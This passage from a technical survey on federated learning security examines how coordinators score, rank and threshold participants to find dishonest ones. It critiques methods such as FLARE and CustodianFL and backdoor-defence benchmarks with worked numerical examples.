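*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) applies QI's rules to FedGT's groups, which makes QI usable when everyone takes part in every round. The coordinator compares each group with the other groups in the same round and with those in the rounds before and after. The groups change from round to round on a fixed schedule, because keeping them the same did not improve FedGT. Clustering then divides the participants into suspected attackers and others.

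The experiments had 15 participants and 20 rounds, and the dishonest participants shifted all their labels by one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. "Cosine" is a comparison method that uses individual updates, so it doesn't keep them private.

| Data | Dishonest participants | QI, many rounds | FedGT, many rounds | Cosine, many rounds | QI, one round | FedGT, one round |
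|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, identical distributions | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Skin images | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Skin images | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Using many rounds helped both methods, even though the one-round figures come from each method's best round. On the skewed CIFAR-10 data, QI did better than the cosine score despite having less information. But the results varied a lot between runs. With one attacker on those data, the standard deviation of QI's score was 0.36. One attacker among 15 is also a base rate of 7%, more than three times the invented population's rate.

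In a separate experiment, participants had different amounts of label noise, and the combined method ranked them fairly well. The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the true order (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.94 for identical distributions, 0.79 for skewed CIFAR-10 data and 0.68 for the skin images. FedGT's correlations over many rounds were 0.76, 0.43 and 0.30, respectively.

The method may reveal more than FedGT does in a single round. Late in training, a participant's model hardly changes between rounds. If the coordinator sees the sum of the models from participants 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one round and from 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the next, subtraction gives roughly the difference between the models of participants 4 and 5. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of safer schedules as an open problem. Testing groups in every round also repeats FedGT's extra communication.

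### Scores that participants compute themselves

Participants can also do the scoring, which avoids small groups altogether. Each participant knows its own update, so it can work out what the shared model would be without it. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, have participants evaluate such models on a common test set and report the results. An obvious problem is that participants could exaggerate their own value. Their "Everybody-Else" score therefore leaves out a participant's own report and adds up the others':

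$$\text{EE}_i \propto \sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad r_j = [v(M) - v(M_0+U_j)] + [v(M-U_j) - v(M_0)]$$

Here $v$ is a model's performance, $M_0$ and $M$ are the shared models before and after the round, and $U_j$ is participant $j$'s contribution. The report $r_j$ is high if the model does well without $j$ and badly with $j$ alone. With nine participants, the Spearman correlation with a measure of contribution that takes much more computation was 0.89 to 0.95 on four data sets. With 15 participants, it fell to 0.84 to 0.87.

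Participants cannot directly raise their own scores, but they can raise their rank by reporting a lower value. $\text{EE}_i$ is proportional to the total of all reports minus $r_i$, so participants with lower reports rank higher. Suppose three participants should report 4, 5 and 9. Their scores before rescaling are 14, 13 and 9, so the third is the most suspect. If it reports 1 instead, the scores become 6, 5 and 9, and it ranks as the least suspect.

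Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can lower the others' scores this way, and suggest replacing the sum with a median or looking for anomalous reports. In their detection experiment, Everybody-Else gave the lowest score to a label-flipping attacker more often than two simpler methods did. However, they don't describe a test in which the attacker also sent false reports.

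## Combining signals into one score and measuring how well it ranks

A coordinator that computes several scores for each participant has to merge them into one before it can decide whom to test first. The reputation system in *FLARE* combines a participant's history, a comparison with the other updates in the round, and metadata. It uses the resulting score to lower participants' weight or exclude them, without a direct test. A coordinator could use the same score to decide whom to test, starting with the participants who have the lowest reputations.

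### FLARE's three components

The consistency component compares a participant's update with a moving average of its own past updates, $\bar\Delta_k$:

$$r_{k,1}^t = 0.7\, r_{k,1}^{t-1} + 0.3\,\cos(\Delta_k^t,\ \bar\Delta_k^{t-1})$$

A participant whose updates keep roughly the same direction scores near 1, whether it is honest or pushes the model in the same harmful direction every round. The component therefore mainly identifies participants whose behavior changes.

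The anomaly component starts from the diagonal Mahalanobis distance $d_k$ between the participant's update and the mean update of the round:

$$r_{k,2}^t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_k \le 2.5 \\ e^{-0.5(d_k - 2.5)} & \text{if } d_k > 2.5 \end{cases}$$

A distance of 3.5 gives a score of 0.61, and a distance of 6.5 gives 0.14.

The cut-off of 2.5 seems too low for models of this size. The squared distance has one term for each parameter, and each term averages about 1 across participants. In the smallest model in the experiments, with 431,000 parameters, a typical distance would be about 657, and every participant would score almost zero. The cut-off makes more sense if the coordinator divides the distance by the square root of the number of parameters. But the experiments had only ten participants in each round, so no update could be more than three standard deviations from the mean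 on any parameter. The scaled distance could never exceed 3, and the anomaly score could never fall below 0.78. *FLARE* updates its variance estimates incrementally, which would remove this limit if those estimates carry over from earlier rounds.

The temporal component uses metadata:

$$r_{k,3}^t = 0.7\, p_k + 0.3\,\frac{1}{1+v_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of recent rounds in which the participant took part, and $v_k$ is the variance of its response times. The result depends on the unit of time. If response times have a standard deviation of two seconds, the fraction is 0.20 when the coordinator measures in seconds and 0.999 when it measures in minutes.

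### Weights that change from round to round

*FLARE* gives more weight to components that seem to distinguish well between participants in the current round. For each component $j$, the coordinator computes

$$\eta_j = \text{var}_j \times \text{sep}_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\eta_j}}{e^{\eta_1}+e^{\eta_2}+e^{\eta_3}}$$

where $\text{var}_j$ is the variance of the component across participants. The separation, $\text{sep}_j$, is the gap between its average for participants that already had a very low reputation and its average for everyone else.

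Before turning the $\eta_j$ into weights, the coordinator multiplies them by fixed factors. Early in training it uses 1.3 for the anomaly component and 0.8 for consistency, because honest updates still vary a lot. Later it uses 1.5 for consistency and 1.2 for the temporal component. If past detections suggest that participants are scaling up their updates, it also doubles the anomaly component's $\eta$. Finally, it averages the new weights with the previous round's in a ratio of 70 to 30.

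Suppose that late in training, during a scaling attack, the components have these values:

| Component | Variance | Separation | $\eta$ after the fixed factors | Weight | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0090 | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| Anomaly | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.0960 | 0.354 | 0.348 |
| Temporal | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.322 | 0.325 |

The last column assumes equal weights in the previous round. The anomaly component has by far the largest $\eta$, but its weight rises only from 0.333 to 0.348. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the products are usually small. The exponential formula turns small products into nearly equal weights, so the weighting adapts very little with these settings.

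The separation is also somewhat circular, because the coordinator doesn't know who is dishonest and relies on its own earlier reputations. A component that wrongly lowered some participants' reputations earlier will seem to separate the groups well. Results from direct tests would be a better basis for the weights.

### One participant's score

Suppose a participant had a consistency score of 0.80, and this round's update has a cosine of 0.30 with its past average. Its scaled anomaly distance is 3.5. It took part in six of the last ten rounds, and its response times have a variance of 1. Its components are:

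- consistency: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65
- anomaly: $e^{-0.5(3.5-2.5)}$ = 0.61
- temporal: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

With the weights from the table, its reputation is

$$R = 0.327(0.65) + 0.348(0.61) + 0.325(0.57) \approx 0.61$$

Equal weights would also give 0.61.

The coordinator then compares this reputation with a threshold that changes during training:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,a$$

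Here $c$ measures how far the shared model has settled down, and $a$ is the share of recent updates that looked suspicious. If $c$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.69. *FLARE* sorts participants into three classes, cut at the threshold and at half of it:

| Class | Reputation | In this example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | $\Theta$ or more | 0.69 or more | Full weight |
| Suspicious | From $\Theta/2$ to $\Theta$ | 0.345 to 0.69 | Weight of $R/\Theta$ |
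| Untrusted | Below $\Theta/2$ | Below 0.345 | Exclusion |

The participant is suspicious and gets a weight of 0.61/0.69 = 0.88. The formula for combining updates differs slightly. It multiplies each update by $R$ and by the sample count, so an inflated sample count would still increase a participant's influence.

### Reputation steps

After each round, a participant's reputation rises by 0.05 if it is at least half the threshold and falls by 0.15 otherwise. The reputation of the participant in the example would rise from 0.61 to 0.66 even though the system classifies that participant as suspicious.

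The larger penalty is meant to stop dishonest participants from quickly regaining trust. Three good rounds make up for one bad one, so a participant that attacks in fewer than a quarter of its rounds gains reputation overall, even if the coordinator detects every attack. The alternating attackers in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, just enough to lose 0.01 reputation per round on average.

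As printed, the algorithm in *FLARE* applies the steps to all participants in every round, including those the coordinator did not pick. If the threshold stays at 0.69, an idle participant with a reputation of 0.40 rises to 0.85 after nine rounds, while one with 0.30 falls to zero after two. When the coordinator next picks a participant, it replaces the stepped value with a newly computed score, so the steps mostly affect who gets picked. Since the coordinator favours participants with high reputations, one that falls to zero may never be picked again and given a new score.

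### Alternatives to a weighted average

In a weighted average, good scores can make up for a very bad one. In the example, a participant with perfect consistency and temporal scores but an anomaly score of zero, meaning its update looks extremely unusual, has a reputation of 0.65 and keeps 94% of its weight. FLARE limits the damage by cutting every update down to the median length, but this doesn't correct a harmful direction.

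A coordinator that only needs a list of participants to test could rank them by their worst component instead. This would catch participants that stand out in one way, but it would also give honest participants more chances to score badly. If each of three independent components flagged 5% of honest participants, 14% would have at least one flag. In the invented population of 1,000, about 140 honest participants would be flagged, with only 50 tests available.

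If the coordinator has results from earlier tests, it can weight each signal by how much more often it occurs among dishonest participants. Suppose one warning sign appears in 60% of dishonest participants and 6% of honest ones, and another in 30% and 15%. The first makes dishonesty ten times as likely relative to honesty, and the second makes it twice as likely. The invented population has 20 dishonest participants for every 980 honest ones, so for a participant with both signs the odds are

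$$\frac{20}{980} \times 10 \times 2 \approx 0.41$$

which is a probability of 29%. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent within each group. If the second sign only repeated the information in the first, the probability would be 17%. Scores computed from the same update, such as FLARE's consistency and anomaly components, are unlikely to be fully independent.

### What FLARE's experiments measured

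*FLARE* reports tests with 100 participants, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds. The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The CIFAR-10 model was 92.2% accurate when 5% of participants sent random noise and 85.1% accurate when 30% did.

Removing one part of the system at a time lowered accuracy by these averages:

| Part removed | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
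|---|---|
| Reduced weights for suspicious participants | 8.38 |
| Scoring on several components | 7.61 |
| Changing threshold | 5.91 |
| Anomaly component | 5.57 |
| Reputation steps | 4.52 |
| Consistency component | 4.16 |
| Limit on update length | 3.91 |
| Temporal component | 2.75 |
| Privacy noise | 1.77 |

All three components seem to help, the anomaly component most. However, the largest drop in accuracy came from changing how the coordinator uses a score, not how it computes one, so the table measures the whole defence rather than the ranking. It is unclear why the temporal component helped, since the attacks changed labels or updates but not response times. It is also unclear why removing the privacy noise lowered accuracy, when this should have made updates easier to score and the average more accurate.

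The paper also reports F1 scores for detection. On CIFAR-10, F1 was between 0.77 and 0.79 under four simple attacks but fell to 0.293 under an attack in which colluding participants imitate the statistics of honest updates. On SVHN, the same attack lowered F1 from about 0.89 to 0.226.

These figures may not measure detection at all. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* uses the standard definition, which depends on true positives ($TP$), false positives ($FP$) and missed attackers ($FN$):

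$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With no attackers, there are no true positives, so F1 is zero if the coordinator flags anyone and undefined if it flags nobody. *FLARE* nevertheless reports an F1 of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 with no attack. The F1 scores of 0.293 and 0.226 also match the image models' accuracies under the imitation attack, 29.3% and 22.6%. At least some of the F1 scores probably measure how well the model classifies images.

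Under either interpretation, the imitation attack defeated the system on CIFAR-10. The model's loss rose to 3.85, compared with about 1.49 without an attack. Giving each of the ten classes an equal probability would have produced a loss of 2.30.

### Measures that suit a ranking

A ranking needs a measure that depends on the order of participants. A common one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest participant has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one:

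$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

$P$ is the set of dishonest participants, $Q$ is the set of honest ones, and each bracket is 1 for a correctly ordered pair, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. If two dishonest participants score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the brackets for the six pairs add up to 4.5, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

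The AUC counts mistakes anywhere in the list, but a coordinator with 50 tests cares only about the first 50 places. Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked participants who are dishonest. The two measures can disagree badly, as these rankings of the invented population show:

| Ranking | AUC | Dishonest participants in the top 50 | Precision in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
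| Perfect | 1.00 | 20 | 40% |
| The 80 unusual honest participants first, then all 20 dishonest | 0.92 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 dishonest first, everyone else in random order | 0.75 | about 10 | about 21% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1 on average | 2% |

The coordinator would test only honest participants despite the high AUC of 0.92. Precision among the top $k$ is more useful here. Ideally, it is reported with the share of dishonest participants caught, because even a perfect ranking reaches only 40% precision when 20 participants are dishonest and 50 are tested. Precision and F1 depend on the base rate. A random ranking has a precision of 2% in this population but 20% in an experiment where a fifth of participants are dishonest.

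*FedEDAuth* (2026), a method for detecting counterfeit computer chips, combines several anomaly measures into a suspicion score. Five of the 50 participants were compromised, and they consistently ranked as the five most suspicious, so precision among the top five was 100%. They were probably easy to find, since nearly all of the data points from some of them were outliers.

A high AUC can also come from differences that existed before any attack. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, suggest a control for this. They compute the AUC for the participants whose data they corrupt, then repeat the calculation for the same participants in a run with clean data. If a score has an AUC of 0.80 in the corrupted run and 0.75 in the clean one, most of the apparent detection reflects which participants the experimenters chose. The risk is greatest in small experiments,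 because two corrupted participants out of ten give only 16 pairs of corrupted and clean participants to compare.

Scott and colleagues also compared corrupted and clean examples held by the same participant, which removes most of the differences between participants. For randomly flipped labels, the model's loss had an average AUC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on SVHN. Measures of the model's uncertainty were no better than chance, because a model can be confident about a picture whose label is wrong. For noisy pictures, the best uncertainty measure had an AUC of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on SVHN, slightly higher than the loss, which had 0.64 on both. A fixed set of weights is therefore unlikely to suit both kinds of corruption. Participants also calculate these signals on their own devices, so a dishonest participant could misreport them.

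Some papers use AUC to evaluate the shared model instead of the ranking of participants. In *iGRAIL* (2026), a federated system for healthcare, it measures how well the model separates positive from negative cases. AUC falls sharply for ordinary federated learning after an attack in round 6, but this doesn't show whether the system ranked the attackers correctly.

### Why model accuracy does not measure ranking

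The finished model's accuracy depends on much besides the ranking, including how harmful the attack is and what the coordinator does with suspicious updates. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged even if the coordinator misses every attacker. Accuracy can also stay high when a detector flags many honest participants, if the remaining participants hold similar data.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, tested six detectors without any attackers. FLAME flagged 39.3% of honest participants and produced a model with 72.6% accuracy, while RFLBAT flagged only 7.7% and produced a model with 70.7% accuracy. FLAME would look like the better detector if judged by accuracy alone, but at that rate it would flag about 385 honest participants in the invented population.

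The success rate of a backdoor is not a reliable measure either. Against IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, Multi-Krum identified 81.8% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, yet the backdoor still worked 100% of the time. The updates it missed may have been enough to plant the backdoor. But Dao and colleagues observed that optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any participant had started poisoning it, because the triggers exploited weaknesses the model already had, which even a perfect ranking of participants would not fix.

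### Published claims under realistic conditions

Dao and colleagues tested the same six detectors against five backdoor attacks, with 10% of participants dishonest. The coordinator chose participants at random, ten out of 100 for CIFAR-10 and 30 out of 3,550 for FEMNIST, a handwriting data set. The table gives the false positive rates from the runs without attackers and results for the simplest attack, which uses a fixed trigger.

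| Detector | CIFAR-10, precision | CIFAR-10, recall | FEMNIST, precision | FEMNIST, recall | False positive rate, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
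| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 5% |

No detector did well on both data sets. DeepSight found most of the malicious updates on FEMNIST but hardly any on CIFAR-10, while Multi-Krum did much better on CIFAR-10. BackdoorIndicator caught more than 93% of malicious updates in the other four CIFAR-10 attacks, but its precision was never above 14%. It caught so many because it flagged almost every participant, which also produced many false positives.

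The experimenters gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real coordinator would not know. It flagged exactly that many, so its precision and recall both equal its precision among the top $k$. Its false positive rate of zero in rounds without attackers is not evidence of accuracy, because it had no updates to flag in those rounds.

FLDetector did far better in its original handwriting experiments, where everyone took part in every round and the coordinator had a complete history for each participant. In the benchmark, a FEMNIST participant took part about once in 118 rounds on average, and FLDetector's precision on that dataset was about the same as random flagging. On CIFAR-10, its precision and recall were the same across all five attacks, which suggests that the type of attack did not affect which participants it flagged.

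The benchmark also casts doubt on some claims about attacks. Dao and colleagues found errors in the published code of several attacks, and one attack became much weaker after they corrected its code. An attack that splits its trigger among several participants did worse than a fixed trigger, contrary to its original paper, because random selection rarely put all the attackers in the same round.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies learning without a coordinator, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. It tested 13 defences with 20 participants, 15% of them dishonest. Against IBA on CIFAR-10, every defence failed, and the backdoor worked at least 67.7% of the time for the worst-affected honest participant. The defences failed even when participants' data followed the same distribution, so differences in their data alone cannot explain the failures.

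In other cases, heterogeneity made a large difference. On traffic-sign images, Multi-Krum held Neurotoxin, a less adaptive attack, to a 6.0% success rate with identically distributed data, but the rate rose to 77.3% with moderately skewed data. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute such failures to the assumption that honest updates lie close together.

The benchmark also includes Neurotoxin attacks on smartphone movement data, with and without a central server. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a third method limited the attack's success rate to about 16% to 21%. All three did worse without a server, because each participant sees only its neighbours' models and its own model gradually absorbs the backdoor. The results without a server therefore probably overstate how badly the methods would do for a coordinator. The benchmark measures accuracy and attack success rather than precision and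 recall, so it doesn't show how well these methods rank participants.

Chen and colleagues built a third benchmark, TFLlib, to compare idealised attacks with more realistic ones. In the realistic tests, at most 10% of participants were malicious, the coordinator chose participants at random, and devices differed in their data, speed and connections. Backdoors that worked almost everywhere in the idealised tests became much less reliable. Only one attack remained consistently effective on hospital records, although several still succeeded on pictures and text. On shopping records, one attack briefly succeeded often, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, which would have revealed the attack.

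These tests used plain FedAvg, so they measure how strong attacks are, not how well detectors work. But they still matter for detection, because attackers who rarely take part leave little history. If the coordinator picks 10% of participants at random each round, the chance of picking a particular one five times in a row is 0.001%. In FLARE's experiments, which used the same selection rate, the average participant took part in only 20 of 200 rounds.

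Few companies have adopted such defences. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial federated learning platforms, and only two, IBM's and Alibaba's, include methods for resisting malicious updates. They attribute the low adoption to complexity, computing costs and the need for additional infrastructure. For these two platforms, they name Krum and a related rule, Bulyan, which change how the coordinator combines updates but do not choose participants for testing.

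## Setting the threshold

Risk scores rank participants, but the coordinator still has to decide how high a score must be to flag a participant. Most rules for setting this threshold assume something about how honest participants' scores are distributed. If the assumption is wrong, the coordinator can flag many times more honest participants than it expected.

Suppose ten participants have risk scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0, 3.0 and 5.0. The participants at 3.0 and 5.0 are dishonest, and the one at 2.0 is honest but has unusual data. Common rules disagree about whom to flag:

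| Rule | Cut-off | Value here | Scores flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | $\mu + 3\sigma$ | 5.73 | None |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD | 1.72 | 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 |
| Interquartile range | $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$ | 3.65 | 5.0 |
| Quantile of honest scores | 95th percentile in known-honest rounds | 1.50 (assumed) | 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 |
| Two-group split | Midpoint between the groups' means | 2.56 | 3.0, 5.0 |
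| Fixed number | The three highest scores | None needed | 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 |

Only the two-group split gets the right answer here, but it would also split a group in which everyone was honest.

### The mean plus a number of standard deviations

In CustodianFL, Han and colleagues remove every participant whose score exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, without a direct test. They prove that if scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of wrongly flagging an honest participant is at most

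$$\frac{e^{-\lambda^2/2}}{\lambda\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The table compares this bound with the exact probability for a normal distribution. The last column gives the Cantelli bound, $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, which holds for a distribution of any shape.

| $\lambda$ | CustodianFL's bound | Exact, if normal | Limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.4% | 30.9% | 80% |
| 1 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 50% |
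| 2 | 2.70% | 2.28% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.148% | 0.135% | 10% |

The bound is tight at $\lambda = 3$ but almost useless at 0.5, Han and colleagues' default. A cut-off of three standard deviations could never flag anyone among their usual ten participants, because no z-score in a group of ten can exceed 3. The bound also treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as properties of honest participants, but the coordinator calculates them from everyone's scores, including the attackers'.

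The argument that scores are normally distributed is weak. Each score is a distance computed by summing squared differences over thousands of parameters. Such a sum is nearly normal if the parameters vary independently and by similar amounts, but the parameters of a neural network generally do neither. In the extreme case where all the variation lies along one direction, a three-sigma cut-off would flag about 0.9% of honest participants, nearly seven times the intended share.

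The assumption also leads to a prediction that seems wrong. One network in the experiments has 7,936 parameters in the layer that CustodianFL scores. If those parameters behaved as the proof requires, the standard deviation of honest models' distances would be only 0.8% of the average distance. But Han and colleagues write that honest models can vary significantly early in training because participants hold different data.

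They also cite the central limit theorem to argue that scores become approximately normal with 30 or more participants, but that theorem is about averages. Adding participants makes their average score more predictable, but it doesn't change the shape of the distribution that individual scores come from.

A minority with unusual data can make the combined scores non-normal, even if each group's scores are normal. In the invented population of 1,000, suppose the scores of the 900 ordinary participants have a mean of 0, those of the 80 unusual participants have a mean of 4, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The combined 980 scores have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 1.48, so the three-sigma cut-off is 4.78. It flags about 18 honest participants, nearly all of them unusual, instead of the one or two expected under a normal distribution.

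Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025) use the same type of cut-off in *FedNIA* without assuming normality. Their coordinator feeds random noise into each submitted model and scores how unusual the model's internal responses are. They acknowledge that a model with a high score isn't necessarily malicious, but FedNIA excludes flagged models without testing them directly. Without any assumption about the distribution, setting $\lambda = 3$ guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 10%.

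### Medians and quartiles

The robust version of this cut-off uses the median and the MAD:

$$\text{median} + \lambda \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. This rule works only if most participants are honest and have similar scores, and it works best if those scores are roughly symmetric around the median.

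Its resistance to attackers makes it harsher on minorities, because the ordinary majority largely determines what counts as normal. In the example with 900 ordinary and 80 unusual participants, the cut-off at $\lambda = 3$ falls from 4.78 to 3.45, so the coordinator flags about 57 of the unusual participants instead of 18.

The interquartile range is another robust measure of spread. It is the distance between the first quartile, $Q_1$, which has a quarter of the scores below it, and the third quartile, $Q_3$, which has a quarter above it. The upper cut-off is

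$$Q_3 + c\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

With the conventional $c = 1.5$, the threshold for normally distributed scores is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.35% of scores exceed it. The rule tolerates fewer attackers than the median does, because $Q_3$ becomes unreliable once more than a quarter of the scores are abnormal. In the ten-participant example, the three highest scores raise $Q_3$ to 2.0, and the rule misses the dishonest participant who scored 3.0.

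*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) applies this rule to individual parameters instead of participants' scores. For each parameter, the coordinator compares the values in all the updates and reverses the sign of any value that is too high or too low. The paper does not report its value of $c$. If $c$ was 1.5 and honest values were normally distributed, about 0.7% would fall outside the two limits, or about 7,000 values in an honest update to a million parameters. A coordinator that flagged every participant with an outlying value would therefore flag honest ones too, but it could use each participant's share of outlying values as a risk score.

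FedDLAD first divides participants into a trusted and an untrusted group by how isolated their models are from the others. With skewed data, this step alone left a backdoor working 96.3% of the time on clothing images, 85.6% on house numbers and 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Adding the interquartile rule reduced these rates to 1.8%, 1.8% and 8.2%.

Much of this improvement came from reversing the outlying values; replacing them with zero or the median worked far less well. But reversal is harsh on honest participants with unusual data. If most participants send values near 0 for some parameter and a clinic with rare cases sends +0.5, the coordinator changes the clinic's value to −0.5 and moves the model away from what the clinic's data support.

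A final "pardon" step readmits untrusted participants whose updates point in a similar direction to the trusted group's average. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on skewed data. But it doesn't test participants directly, and it is unlikely to readmit an honest participant whose data produce updates in a different direction. Ding and colleagues measure accuracy and backdoor success but not how many honest participants the system classifies as untrusted or pardons.

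### Calibrating on honest rounds

A coordinator doesn't need to assume a particular distribution of scores if it has scores from rounds in which it knows every participant was honest. It chooses an acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the updates from those rounds fall below. This assumes that future honest scores will resemble the earlier ones.

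Janardhan and colleagues use this method in their governance framework. They measure each update's distance from the median update and standardise it using the median and MAD of that round's distances. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile from calibration rounds with honest participants, some with similar data and some with skewed data, and fix it before the final test. Fixing it in advance matters because experimenters who choose a cut-off after seeing the test results can make almost any detector look better than it is.

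The cut-off is also evidence that the scores are not normally distributed. It was 0.9499 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.94 standardised units above the median. In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is at 1.64, and only 0.16% of scores exceed 2.94. In the calibration rounds, about 5% did, roughly 30 times as many. Part of the difference probably comes from estimating the median and MAD from only ten participants, but a coordinator that relied on the normal formula would still underestimate how many scores exceed its cut-off.

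In the final test, the framework flagged every malicious update, but it also flagged 121 of 1,250 honest updates (9.68%) from participants with skewed data, nearly twice the intended 5%. This is probably because the calibration set one cut-off that 95% of updates from similar and skewed data combined would pass, which was too strict for the skewed data. The malicious updates were also easy to detect, since the attackers reversed their updates and tripled their size.

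One flag lowered a participant's weight and two in a row led to quarantine, both without a direct test. Other checks had a larger effect on honest participants. In the last round of the skewed-data experiments, the framework quarantined 15 of 50 honest participants across all five runs. Four had repeated anomalies, and 11 had reported measurements that differed too much from the recalculated ones. The framework also reduced the weight of 26 others for failing a fairness check.

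The fairness check shows what can happen when the threshold comes from a policy instead of honest data. It allowed a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the shares of men and women for whom a model predicted a high income. The average gap was 17.5 points even when every participant was honest and held similar data. In that setting, the framework intervened against 99.76% of updates. Raising the limit to 15 points reduced that share only to 98.80%, because the limit was still below the average gap.

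Known-honest rounds are harder to obtain outside a simulation. A coordinator could use devices it controls or participants that recently passed a direct test, but their data may not resemble everyone else's. The coordinator also needs many scores to estimate a strict cut-off. With 1,000 honest scores, only one would lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a single odd update could move the threshold a long way.

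### Thresholds that change during training

Honest participants' scores change during training, so a cut-off that suits the early rounds may not suit later ones. FLARE raises the minimum reputation it requires as the shared model converges. Other methods recalculate the cut-off from the current round's scores.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a two-group split for cosine similarities, where a low score is suspicious. The coordinator starts with the mean as the threshold $T$, divides the scores into those below and above it, and moves the threshold to the midpoint of the two groups' means:

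$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{mean(lower group)} + \text{mean(upper group)}}{2}$$

The method repeats this until the threshold stops changing. It assumes that there really are two groups and that the less similar group is malicious. In the ten-participant example, where a high score is suspicious, applying it to just the seven ordinary honest scores would set a threshold of 0.97 and flag four of them. FLDetector reduces the risk of flagging honest participants by first testing statistically whether there is more than one group.

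Before splitting the scores, the coordinator cubes them to separate honest and malicious participants more clearly. This also makes the threshold stricter. If most honest participants have a cosine of 0.9 and the attackers have 0.3, the midpoint without cubing is 0.6. With cubing, the scores become 0.729 and 0.027, and their midpoint of 0.378 corresponds to an original cosine of 0.72. An unusual honest participant with a cosine of 0.65 would pass only without cubing.

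### Flagging a fixed number

The coordinator can avoid setting a threshold by flagging the same number of participants every round. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a defence that scores each participant by the share of its submitted data representations that a detector classifies as poisoned. The coordinator then removes the $m$ highest-scoring participants without a direct test. This works if the coordinator knows how many participants are dishonest, or at least the maximum. In a round with no attackers, all $m$ removals are mistakes.

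A cut-off can have the same effect without being described as a fixed number. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, examines an earlier method, WEF-Defense, for finding participants that fake their training. It flags everyone whose score exceeds

$$\max_j s_j - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The highest-scoring participant always exceeds this cut-off, even if everyone is honest. Nakamura's replacement doesn't require the coordinator to know how many participants are faking. It combines clustering with a cut-off based on the round's median and MAD, and its average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings.

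Flagging a fixed number of participants makes more sense when a flag only leads to a test. If the coordinator can run 50 tests, it can test the 50 participants with the highest scores. It needs a threshold if it wants to stop testing when the remaining scores look ordinary, or if a flag has consequences besides testing.

### Base rates

Even a fairly accurate threshold produces mostly false flags when few participants are dishonest. Suppose the coordinator chooses a cut-off with these results in the invented population:

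| Group | Participants | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Honest, ordinary data | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Honest, unusual data | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% |

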